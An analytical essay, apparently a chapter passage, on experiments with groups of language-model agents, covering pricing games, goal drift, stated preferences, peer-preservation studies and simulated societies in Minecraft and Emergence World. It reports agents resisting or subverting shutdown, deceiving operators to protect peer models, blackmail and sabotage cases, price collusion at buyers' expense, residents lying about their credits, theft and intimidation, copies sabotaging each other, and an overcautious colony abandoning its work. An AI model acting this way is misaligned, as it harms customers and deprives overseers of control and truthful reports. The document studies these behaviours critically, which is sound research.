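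A lockout doesn't establish dominance either, because a copy that has lost access to the computer can't choose whether to yield. The runs that ended in passivity come closer to showing dominance, but Anthropic started each run with new copies, so no ranking could carry over from one run to the next.

We can't infer from the experiment how common such conflicts are. Anthropic says behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the design, but gives no details. The researchers gave the copies contradictory tasks and administrator rights over the shared machine, a combination that is rare in normal use, according to the commentary. All the agents were Claude models, and Anthropic published the results as a blog post without code or a technical paper.

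### Why prices can stay high without an agreement

Competing agents can also cooperate at others' expense. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a market where all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

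When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but doesn't report how high the prices were. Sellers of identical goods would also charge identical prices if they competed fiercely, since each would have to match the cheapest. To distinguish collusion from competition, one needs to know what the sellers would have charged if they had competed.

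Economists have a standard game for this. Two sellers with a cost of 1 per unit set their prices at the same time, round after round. If one charges p and its rival charges r, the first sells

q = 100e^(4(2 − p)) / (e^(4(2 − p)) + e^(4(2 − r)) + 1)

units and earns p − 1 on each. The 1 at the end of the formula stands for customers who buy from neither. If the game lasted one round, both sellers would charge about 1.473, because neither could then gain by changing its price alone. A monopolist that owned both would charge 1.925.

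| This seller's price | Rival's price | This seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.925 | 1.925 | 33.75 |
| 1.662 | 1.925 | 41.17 |
| 1.473 | 1.473 | 22.29 |

The middle row shows the most a seller can earn in one round by undercutting a rival that charges the monopoly price. The cut earns it an extra 7.42 in that round. But if both sellers respond to any cut by charging 1.473 for one round before returning to 1.925, the seller that made the cut earns about 63.5 over the two rounds, compared with 67.5 if it had left its price alone.

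This works without any promise between the sellers, as long as each expects the other to respond to a price cut. Carrying out the punishment is in a seller's own interest, because a seller that expects its rival to charge 1.473 can do no better than to charge 1.473 itself. The sellers must be able to see each other's prices, and they must care about later rounds. If a seller valued the next round's profit at less than about 65% of this round's, a single round of punishment would not deter it from cutting its price.

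### Algorithms that learned to punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple software can learn such a strategy by trial and error. They used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which each seller keeps a table of how valuable each price is likely to be after each recent history of prices. After every round, it updates the entry for the price it has just charged:

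new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value available next round)

Here α sets how quickly the seller learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives to future profits. Punishment affects the seller's choices through the last term. A price cut that brings a large profit now but leads to a price war ends up with a low value in the table.

The algorithms settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly level but well above the competitive one. They punished a price cut for a limited time, then gradually raised prices again. Collusion weakened as the number of sellers grew but remained substantial with three or four.

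Calvano and colleagues argue that high prices alone do not prove collusion. They cite a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak of algorithms that choose how much to produce. Algorithms with no memory of past rounds cut output even more than algorithms with memory did. Lower output raises prices, but the algorithms without memory could not punish rivals, so they may have just failed to learn the most profitable strategy.

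The main practical doubt was speed, because learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds and few companies would let software experiment with their prices for that long. However, prices began to rise much earlier.

### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents play nearly the same pricing game for 300 rounds. Each agent saw up to 100 past rounds and its own notes from the previous round. The agents could not exchange messages, and their prompts did not mention that the rival was a computer.

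The researchers ran the game 21 times with each of two prompts. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit. The first added that it should not do anything to undermine profitability, and the second added that lower prices usually bring more sales. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both prompts, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's.

To find out whether the agents were trying to avoid price wars, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to an early round and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's price rose by 0.039 on average, about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. The procedure also erased the agent's other notes, which could have affected the price. But when they inserted sentences about undercutting in the same way, prices fell by 0.038, so the sentences' content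 evidently mattered.

It is less clear that these agents were colluding in the strict sense that Calvano and colleagues use. Fish and colleagues found that an agent tended to lower its price after its rival did, which is consistent with punishment, but the response was small. Even with the first prompt, when a rival's price was 0.10 lower, the agent's next price was only about 0.01 lower. If that average held for larger cuts, and a seller permanently cut its price from 1.925 to 1.662, its rival would eventually lower its own price by only about 0.05. The seller that made the cut would then earn about 39 a round, still more than the 33.75 it earned before.

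The average may hide harsher responses to big cuts, but two other results suggest that the threat of punishment was weak. When the two sellers had different prompts, the one that charged less earned more. And when the researchers told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should make punishment deter them less, the average price hardly changed (1.685, compared with 1.689 for the most similar prompt). The agents may have been avoiding price wars that their rivals would not have fought very hard. Buyers pay too much whether or not the threat is real, but if misplaced caution is keeping prices high, a seller that noticed how much it could gain by undercutting could bring them down.

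The effect persisted in at least one newer model. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt, and the average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found a weaker effect with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the first prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but with the second, the average price fell below it. How far language models overcharge therefore depends heavily on the model and on a few words in its instructions.

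Garra also tested whether the agents would respond to incentives they hadn't been told about. In seven runs with the first prompt, prices averaged 57% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. A warning in the prompt that somebody was monitoring the market reduced this to 24%. A hidden penalty, which took more from a seller's profit the longer and further the seller overcharged, reduced it to 8%. With so few runs the figures are rough, but they suggest that the agents set prices according to profit and did not favor high prices for their own sake.

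Agents can also avoid competing by selling different things. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that language-model agents divided up the market in a game where they chose quantities of several goods instead of prices. In Anthropic's market, one agent offered in the first round to coordinate who would cover which niches. Such a deal is a collective project at the buyers' expense, but the agents are still pursuing the profits they were instructed to seek.

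### Knowing whom to believe

Working out whether another agent is hostile or merely has different orders partly involves judging how far to trust it. Anthropic tested this judgment by having an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scouts. The scouts were simple scripts, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. Their reports overlapped, so a careful agent could catch the liar by comparing them, but nobody told the agent that a scout might be dishonest. As the lying rate increased, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models generally did better.

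A deserved status hierarchy might begin when listeners learn to discount an unreliable source. But this test had only one listener, so it could not show whether a group would come to trust the same source.

Another test required agents to trust a minority. Groups of four chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but facts known only to individual agents were enough to show that the other was better. Over 400 trials per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, so the groups went wrong because agents kept decisive facts to themselves or failed to press them once a consensus had formed.

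Making agents more suspicious would help them catch the lying scout, but it might also lead them to dismiss the one colleague who knew something important. Anthropic notes that people rely on reputations, courts and peer review to decide whose word to trust, and that agents don't yet have anything equivalent.

### Too many agents on one program

Agents with no conflict of interest can still get in each other's way. When 30 copies of a model started work on a game at once, 18 of them chose the same name for their separate versions of the code. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They all sent requests as fast as they could, and in one run the system accepted only 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests.

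Groups do better when their members can work independently. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, gave them a shared forum and told them to check each other's findings. The agents built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw, although they all had the same prompt. Using the model Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while separate agents searching assigned areas found 21. But the group could look anywhere and used about four times as much computation, measured by the text it processed and produced. Within those assigned areas, the two methods were about equally efficient.

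Building one large program is harder because each agent's work depends on what the others have done. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to make a text-based fantasy game. The agents proposed changes, which became part of the game when somebody merged them. Larger groups merged a smaller share of their proposed changes, and the drop was steepest with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, agents using those two models proposed 876 and 980 changes but merged few of them. Many of the changes conflicted with each other, and the agents abandoned them.

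Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because their agents rarely edited each other's files. The merge rate alone would therefore have made agents that avoided each other look like good collaborators. Anthropic measured how much agents shared files by averaging the share of each file that other agents had written, giving more weight to files the agent had mostly written itself. For example, if an agent wrote 90 of the 100 lines in one file and 10 of the 100 lines in another, others wrote 10% of the first and 90% of the second, and the weighted average is 18%. Only Sonnet 5 had both a fairly high score on this measure and a high merge rate.

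Appointing a leader did not help much. Anthropic tried one prompt that told agents to form teams, one that prescribed the types of team, and one that named an agent as chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. All three led to bad games, with little difference between them. According to the commentary on the experiments, the chief executive had a title but no real control, since it could not cancel work or manage a budget. That is plausible, and it would explain why a label could sway an agent's rating of a film review but not get 80 agents to divide up a program. But Anthropic doesn't report how closely the other agents followed the chief executive's assignments, so the leader may have planned badly or the rest may have ignored a good plan.

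## Tests for goals that nobody assigned

The Claude copies that sabotaged one another and the sellers that kept prices high were pursuing goals from their instructions. To find out whether agents have goals of their own, researchers ask them what they prefer, leave them without a task, or give them a task that conflicts with something else they might want.

### Stable preferences

An agent can hardly have a lasting goal if its preferences change from one question to the next. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot". Each question asked which of two events the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, because a model may favour whichever comes first.

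They then checked whether a single scale of value could account for the answers. Their statistical model gives each outcome x an average value, μ(x), and a variance, σ²(x), which measures how much that value fluctuates from one answer to the next. The chance of choosing x over y is

P = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which converts the gap into a probability. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0 and both have a variance of 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

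The scale fitted larger models better than smaller ones. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of triples, compared with the 25% expected by chance. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and questions about religions, animals, countries and policies. On average, the fitted scales predicted 94.4% of the choices that the researchers held back.

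Some of the preferences that Mazeika and colleagues inferred are alarming. GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American ones, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some people. The researchers calculated these exchange rates by fitting a curve to the value of N units of each good:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

If two goods have the same slope, a, the exchange rate between them is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the gap between their values of b. With a gap of 0.5, the rate is about 1.6 to 1 when the slope is 1, but about 148 to 1 when the slope is 0.1. A model whose answers depend little on quantity can therefore seem to hold an extreme view when it has only a slight preference.

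The preferences also depend on how and where researchers ask. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) cites studies in which models' answers to values questionnaires changed with the prompt's language, the question order and the answer format. Asking about each pair of options in both orders removes some of these effects, but the paper argues that a model's deployment setting still reshapes its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues treat leftover inconsistencies as random variation. This could hide a pattern, because a model that always chose x in one setting and y in another would look indifferent on average.

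In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found large inconsistencies when six models assigned numbers to a person's preferences about flights, apartments and hotels. No single scale fitted the answers. The models were judging what somebody else would want, so the result is more a reason for caution about the method than evidence about the models' own preferences.

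To count as a goal, a preference must also affect what a model does. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time, but these were still only stated choices in hypothetical situations. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used the fitted rankings in behavioural experiments and reported a gap between the models' preferences and their behaviour.

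Anthropic came closer to testing behaviour in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the report it published with the model. Claude saw two options at a time and had to carry out the one it preferred. Some of the options were to do nothing or end the conversation. These opt-out options ranked above 87.2% of the harmful tasks, compared with 7.9% of the tasks with a positive impact. The prompt didn't tell Claude to avoid harm, but developers train models to avoid it, so this preference probably came from people. Claude also preferred tasks that let it do whatever it liked, which is harder to explain this way.

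### Losing sight of an assigned goal

An agent could also drift from its original goal to a different one during a long job. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), an agent manages investments for a fictional company. Its prompt sets one of two goals, either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in, and no stock serves both. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent receives news articles and emails from investors and staff that contain arguments for the other goal, but never an instruction to switch.

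The researchers measured drift as the fall in the share of its budget that the agent invested in the right stocks, compared with when it faced no such pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gave a drift score of 0.2. All four models drifted. With a prompt that only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions. Scores fell significantly when the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal". Much of the drift may have been a reasonable response to a vague brief. A human manager who kept getting emails from unhappy investors might also conclude that the company's priorities had changed.

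Another version of the experiment tested whether a means can become an end. The agent had to pursue a temporary goal, such as making profits to pay for cutting emissions later, and then return to its main goal. The longer it had spent on the temporary goal, the more it drifted from the main one. This resembles how seeking resources might become a goal in its own right. But Arike and colleagues found evidence that the drift occurs because agents become more likely to repeat earlier patterns as the record of their work gets longer.

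Those models date from 2024. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) used the same simulation to test newer ones, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted under pressure over 30 steps. But when they took over a run in which the older GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. In one test, many of the other models recognised the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the inherited stocks that didn't fit it.

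Drift can therefore pass from one agent to another through a shared record. If copy 6 had started writing whatever fault reports got upvotes, a newer model that replaced it and started from its log might do the same. This is another way a group's habits can outlast its members, as the ranks did in the Chicken Coop.

In all these experiments, people supplied both goals, one through the prompt and the other through the emails and articles or a later instruction. The agents lost track of one goal or adopted the other, and none had to invent a goal.

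### Two copies with nothing to do

Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 without assigning them a task and gave them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with spiritual language, emojis or blank messages that stood for silence. The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 conversations Anthropic analysed, an average of about 96 times each.

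Anthropic calls this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, a state that conversations tend towards from many different starting points, and says it did not train the model to behave this way. The model also reached this state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, even though it had a specific task or role in those tests.

The setting may explain much of this. Two chatbots that know they are both AIs, and have been given no other subject, have an obvious shared topic in being AIs. In Anthropic's examples, each copy warmly agrees with the other's last message and adds to it. With nobody to change the subject, even a slight tendency towards spiritual language could build up over 30 turns. The safety tests are harder to explain this way because the model was talking to an auditor and had something else to do.

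When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation at any time, they usually stopped after about seven turns, before the spiritual exchanges began. If they had been seeking this state, we would expect them to stay long enough to reach it. When Anthropic showed Claude the longer transcripts and asked about them, Claude said that such conversations involved things it valued and that they ought to continue. But a model's account of what it values is weak evidence when its behaviour suggests otherwise.

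The themes also vary between models. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's later tests, lists the most common topic in 200 conversations per model. The topic was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72%) and Opus 4 (about 35%), the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (about 50%), and "performativity" for Opus 4.6 (about 46%). Opus 4's figure is much lower than in the original report, possibly because the later tests counted only the main topic of each conversation. An interest that changes this much between versions looks more like a side effect of training than a goal that AI systems tend to develop.

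### Protecting another model from shutdown

Making a model choose between its instructions and another model's survival is a stronger test than conversations about cosmic unity, which don't require the model to defy anyone. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a study led by Dawn Song at the University of California, Berkeley, gave eight models this choice. In one scenario, according to Gizmodo's *LLMs Will Protect Each Other if Threatened, Study Finds*, the model had to delete the files on a server due for decommissioning.

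The models learned only that the other model existed and how it had behaved towards them. All eight acted to protect it in at least some tests, for example by giving misleading answers, interfering with the shutdown or pretending to comply. The rate reached 99% in the most extreme case. Models protected cooperative peers more, but also protected some that they recognised as uncooperative. Song told Fortune (2026) that "peer preservation was not mentioned in the prompt at all".

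An assigned task can explain some other cases of models resisting shutdown. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, several of which sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. How often they did so depended on the clarity and position of the instruction to allow shutdown. Fortune reports that Google DeepMind found that earlier cases of blackmail and sabotage by models facing shutdown came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the goal. Without such language, the risk fell almost to zero.

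This explanation accounts less well for why a model would protect another model, since doing so does nothing to complete the assigned task and may prevent it. A model might protect a cooperative peer because it expects to need that peer's help later, but it has little reason to expect help from an uncooperative one. These results are therefore closer than the others to evidence of an unassigned goal.

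Imitation is a more serious alternative explanation. Human writing contains many stories of people who take risks to save a friend, and a record of good relations with another agent, followed by an order to delete it, resembles the start of one. Fortune (2026) reports in a second article that the researchers themselves suggest the models may be reproducing patterns from human data. The researchers also mention a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity".

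These explanations predict different behavior. If a model has a general aversion to destroying things of value, it should also protect an irreplaceable archive or a person's life's work. If it is trying to keep the other model in existence, it should stop interfering once it learns that a complete backup is safe elsewhere. If it is acting out a story about loyalty, a dry technical record of its past dealings with the other model should affect its behavior less than friendly messages showing the same dealings. Solidarity with AI systems would be the best explanation only if models protected other AI systems more than comparable people or things.

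Another experiment suggests that self-preservation depends heavily on the situation. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang had four models make decisions about shutting down themselves or another model. GPT-4o tried to preserve itself in 1% of cases when the scenario didn't mention another model and in 43% when it did. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate rose from 2% to 83%. If these models had a lasting goal of staying switched on, it should have appeared in both versions. More likely, the mention of a peer changed how they understood the situation.

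Yang sorts the four models' behaviour into three profiles: strategically overriding the shutdown, refusing on normative grounds, and complying fully. An open refusal is a much smaller problem than covert interference because the person in charge can respond to it. Full compliance by a frontier model shows that capable models do not inevitably protect their peers.

### Favouring copies and fellow members

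A model is loyal to a particular group only if it treats its own copies or teammates better than other agents in the same position, so a model that protects AI systems in general may not be. Menon and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that more advanced models may recognise their own writing and prefer it to other models' writing. This could affect how one copy reviews another's work, but preferring a familiar style is different from having a goal of helping the author succeed.

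They also looked for a related effect in the investment simulation. Each model pursued profits for 15 steps before the researchers changed its prompt to require lower emissions. If models rely on their own earlier messages, they might stick with the old goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did too in most cases when it reasoned before answering. Qwen's failure can be explained without assuming that it recognised its own words, since it had also continued GPT-4o-mini's drift.

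Psychologists test people for favouritism by dividing them into groups with meaningless labels and asking them to share out rewards. Researchers could do the same with the six software copies by calling three of them red and three blue, and letting each copy divide time on the test machine between two others. The copies would show favouritism if they gave more time to a copy of their own colour than to one of the other colour when both copies had equally urgent work. Hiding the colours should then remove the difference. The company would have to judge the copies individually to rule out an assigned task as the explanation, because a copy that shares a team score has a good reason to help its team.

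### Identical agents with different personalities

Identical agents start with almost no differences around which groups could form. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) studied what happened when such agents could talk. They placed ten copies of Llama 2, with no task or assigned personality, at random on an empty 50-by-50 grid. At each of 100 steps, every agent sent a message to any agents within five squares, wrote a summary of its situation to serve as its memory, and chose whether to move or stay.

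Before and after the run, the researchers gave each agent the Myers-Briggs test, which sorts people into 16 personality types. At the start, nine agents had the same type and the tenth differed by one letter. By the end, there were five types. Four agents were ISTJ, which the researchers describe as practical and orderly, and three were ENTJ, the outspoken "commander" type. The researchers suggest that the agents may have taken on roles as leaders and followers.

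The test is a poor guide to roles. It turns each trait into one of two letters, and the agents started near the midpoint on three of the four traits, so a small change in their answers could produce a new type. The agents also took the final test with their latest memory in the prompt, and a memory about organising an expedition could easily lead to more decisive answers. The researchers didn't measure whether any agent followed another.

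They did run a control in which no agent could receive messages. Over ten runs at each range, agents showed fewer personality types without messages than with them, so communication seems to increase variety. But ENTJ, the "commander" type, was the most common at every range, even among agents that received no messages. Those agents can't have developed that personality by leading others.

Messages had a clearer effect on movement. Agents rarely chose to stay where they were when they couldn't communicate, but often did when they could, and many of these stops were where their paths crossed. Since the copies were identical, any differences between them must have come from their names, positions and histories, and from the randomness in the model's replies. In El Kandoussi's group chats, copies of a single Llama model remained much more alike than agents that used different models, which suggests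 that such differences are limited.

### A treasure hunt on an empty grid

The Tokyo simulation also produced something that looks like a shared goal. At step 10, agent 0 proposed that the agents find a "hidden treasure", although the grid contained nothing. Six steps later, it claimed that the surrounding trees formed a pattern like a map. Mentions of the treasure and the trees spread through one cluster of agents, while another cluster talked about a cave and a hill. By step 100, agent 0's memory described an alliance of ten agents looking for the treasure, with rotating leaders, regular check-ins and a system for making decisions.

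Nobody had assigned this goal, and the agents had no task that it could serve. It spread through conversation and lasted for most of the run. It probably came from role-play, because a few characters in a mysterious empty field sound like the start of an adventure story, which Llama 2 then continued. There is little sign that the goal affected what the agents did, although a goal that starts as fiction can do so. Agents drifted towards the upper right of the grid whether or not they could exchange messages, and the researchers did not report an organised search.

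The treasure hunt existed only in the agents' messages and memories. Clearing those would presumably end it, and a new run might produce a different story or none. The tendency to protect other models is more persistent, because it appeared in fresh trials and in all eight models Song's team tested. But each model made its own decision, and the study didn't examine whether several agents would work together to protect another. Neither experiment therefore shows a group pursuing an unassigned goal from one job to the next.

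But agents may not need to communicate to act on the same goal. Copies of one model share whatever tendencies its training produced. If a company told copy 2 to shut down copy 4 and copy 2 refused, copy 5 might well refuse the same order, even if the copies had never exchanged a message. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the preferences of different models become more alike as the models get larger, which they attribute mainly to overlapping training data.

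## Simulated societies of language-model agents

Most of the experiments so far gave agents one kind of decision to make, such as what to write in a letter, what price to set or how to vote. In a simulated society, agents have food to find and shelters to build, and are left to organise themselves. In October 2026, Y Combinator Labs, the research lab of an American start-up investor, and Olam Labs, which builds test environments for groups of agents, reported one such experiment, Civ50. They put 50 agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol model, into Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials, build and avoid monsters at night. The agents had three hours and one instruction, to build a thriving civilisation.

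### The first name in the directory

The agents could message one another, write shared documents and look up names in a directory. None of them had a title. According to Berliner Zeitung's *50 KIs sollten eine Zivilisation gründen*, 46 of the other 49 agents sent their first message to Ada, whose name was at the top of the directory. Over the three hours, Ada received 616 direct messages out of about 5,900 messages, while an even split of all messages would have given each agent 118. Ada wrote a plan for the settlement and began deciding what to build, where to store things and who should do which job. Ámbito's *Resultado inesperado* adds that other agents asked Ada for permission before acting.

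Nobody assigned this coordination hierarchy, which began with symmetry breaking. An agent coordinating with 49 copies of itself has to write to one of them first, and the top of a shared list is an obvious choice. If the agents had picked their first contacts at random, Ada would have received one message on average.

The directory therefore explains why Ada led, but the group might have found a leader without it. Researchers could test this by giving each agent its own shuffled directory, as Ashery and colleagues shuffled the letters in the naming game. If the agents then sent their first messages to different recipients and no leader emerged, the shared list would have created the hierarchy as well as determined who led it. If a leader still emerged, perhaps the first agent to post a usable plan, the tendency to centralise would come from the agents.

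Leading doesn't seem to have given Ada the first claim on food that a dominant animal would have. In the colony's best-known dispute, Ada threw a cooked chicken to a hungry agent called Noor, but a third agent, Esme, picked it up and ate it.

### How the colony became a bureaucracy

After 90 seconds, the agents had felled nearly every tree within reach. After nightfall, monsters killed 22 of them before the twentieth minute. By the end, agents had died 34 times. Death was a minor setback, since an agent lost its equipment but reappeared at once. But after the third night, Ada told the others to stop digging and exploring far away, and to wait in lit, closed shelters until they received a short task.

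With most of the colony indoors, food ran short and administration grew. Some agents became fishers, cooks or couriers, and one called Ines recorded who was hungry and which chest held which fish. Four agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to put one piece of bone meal on one wheat plant. Others asked permission before removing grass. An agent named Bram wrote to eleven colleagues asking for string to make a fishing rod, then killed a spider to get it. By then Bram was too hungry to walk to the water and gave the rod away.

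After the chicken was lost, the agents held a review in which they explicitly blamed nobody, and then made a rule that rations must go into chests labelled with names. The word "throw" appeared in 7 messages before the incident and 125 afterwards, 85 of which were warnings. In the berry experiment, Köster and colleagues chose the taboo and rewarded agents for enforcing it. Here the agents wrote a rule themselves and spread it without any reward. They probably borrowed the format of the review, though. Software companies hold "blameless" reviews after breakdowns and have written a great deal about them.

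Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* reports that the colony never really thrived and that the agents abandoned many of their ambitious early tasks. The researchers had seen this pattern in coding agents, which can also fixate on one step or role and become overcautious when something looks risky.

The offices and rules were a collective project, but a weak example of agents forming their own agenda, since they were meant to serve the assigned goal. The retreat into shelters looks more like goal drift. The agents behaved as if their task were to avoid dying, although the game hardly penalised them for it. They may have been treating death as people do in stories about survival. If so, adding a line to the prompt explaining that they lose only equipment when they die should get them to leave the shelters.

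It is unclear whether the colony hid because Ada led it. Her overcautious judgement became the policy of the whole colony, and in a group without a leader some agents might have gone on exploring. But the others were copies of the same model and might have hidden anyway. The researchers ran Civ50 only once and with one model, so there is no leaderless colony to compare it with. They have published the software, so others could run one.

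### Games between GPT and Claude teams

The same researchers also set ten GPT-6.1 Sol agents against ten agents using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in Bed Wars, a Minecraft game in which each team attacks the other's base and defends its own. The GPT agents devised more aggressive and elaborate strategies, while the Claude agents were more defensive. At one point a software fault stopped agents from breaking blocks. The GPT team found the cause and shared workarounds, but several Claude agents concluded that breaking blocks was impossible.

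The teams then played seven games of Mindustry, a strategy game, and the GPT team won six. The researchers described the GPT agents as acting like a hive and concluded that this was better for winning at Mindustry. They described the Claude agents as having a single leader but making decisions fairly democratically.

The games don't establish that. The two teams used different models, so they also differed in other ways, including skill at the game and at working around software faults. The score is also less decisive than it looks, because two equally good teams would produce a 6–1 or 7–0 result, for either side, in one match out of eight. A better test would have each model play both with and without a leader.

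Comparing the games with Civ50 shows that GPT-6.1 Sol agents gathered around Ada in one experiment but worked without an obvious leader in the other. Whether they form a hierarchy must therefore depend on something other than the model, such as the task, the size of the group or how the agents find one another. The researchers changed all of these at once, so we can't tell which mattered.

### Five towns with the same rules

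*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the company Emergence AI, describes a 15-day simulation of a town with ten residents and more than 40 places to visit, including a library, a police station and a town hall. Residents need energy, which drains constantly, and they buy more with credits earned by impressing their neighbours. They can change the town's rules with a 70% vote. Each resident has a role, such as explorer or conflict mediator, and can take more than 120 actions. Three of these count as crimes: punching another resident, stealing credits and setting fire to a building.

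The researchers ran five versions of the town that differed only in the models behind the residents. In four of them all ten residents used the same model. The fifth had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's own summary, and the paper give these results:

| Town | Recorded crimes | Residents alive at the end |
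|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |

A town's crime count did not predict whether its residents survived. The Gemini town had the most crime, yet all its residents survived. Residents die only if they run out of energy or the others vote to remove them, so a punch can't kill them. The Grok town lasted about four days. The GPT-5-mini residents broke almost no rules but did too little to keep themselves alive, and all died within a week. A low crime count can therefore mean either that agents are peaceful or that they aren't doing much.

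The prompts encouraged misconduct. Residents have a need for "influence", which their prompt lets them restore by writing blogs, winning votes, or "assert[ing] social dominance" through physical acts that include punching and intimidating as well as hugging. The same prompt classifies violence as criminal. The conflict mediator has instructions to "manufacture productive conflict", and the intelligence specialist has instructions to take what it can. Akkil and colleagues say they included the criminal actions to create real moral dilemmas.

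The prompts may well explain why there was so much crime overall, but not why one town had 683 crimes and another had none, since all five towns had the same prompts. The experiment shows how differently models respond to a temptation that comes with a warning, but not whether any of them would have turned to violence if the prompts hadn't suggested it.

It is also unclear how repeatable the results are. Akkil and colleagues ran each town "several times" and report the same broad pattern each time, but they don't say how many runs they did, and their figures come from one representative run of each town. Even five runs that all agreed would be statistically compatible with a pattern that appears only 55% of the time. The crime counts for the mixed town also differ, with the company reporting a total of 352 and the paper's breakdown by resident adding up to 237. Akkil and colleagues caution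 against using the results to rank models, and note that they used cheaper models instead of each company's best.

### Order, lies and money

The Claude town was the most orderly. On the first day its residents passed twelve measures, including a tax on inaction. Over the whole run they cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour, which Emergence AI compares to a rubber stamp. The town's constitution required everyone to take part in politics, so the voting was not spontaneous, but the prompt told residents not to vote for everything.

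Some disagreement may have gone unrecorded. A proposal passed automatically once six residents besides its author supported it, and the average number of votes per proposal was 5.7. Voting probably ended at that point in most cases, before the remaining three residents had voted. The early end of voting can't explain all of the agreement, since opponents could have voted early and almost none did. Ten copies of one model may have judged the proposals similarly.

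Claude's residents did less well on honesty, with 18 confirmed cases of lying about how poor they were, more than in any other town. The researchers found these cases by using a language model to search the logs for deception and then checking its findings against the town's records. Typically a resident announced that it had no credits left and would shut down unless somebody sent one, while the records showed that it had credits to spend. The count exaggerates the difference between the towns because a lie told to five neighbours counts as five cases. Claude's cases also occurred over 15 days, while Grok's residents had four confirmed cases in about four days, which is nearly the same daily rate.

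None of the paper's eleven measures captures whether residents deferred to one another or gave up contested resources, so we can't tell from the experiment whether ranks formed. The closest measure is the Gini coefficient for credits, which was 0.48 in the Claude town, 0.51 in the Gemini town and 0.59 in the mixed town. The mixed town's figure covers only its three survivors, and the highest possible value for three is 0.67, so one of them must have held around 90% of their credits. But a rich resident has a high rank only if the others treat it differently because of its wealth.

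### Did the Claude agents learn to steal?

Emergence AI reports that Claude agents in Emergence World's mixed town "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft", although they were peaceful among themselves. It suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its neighbours.

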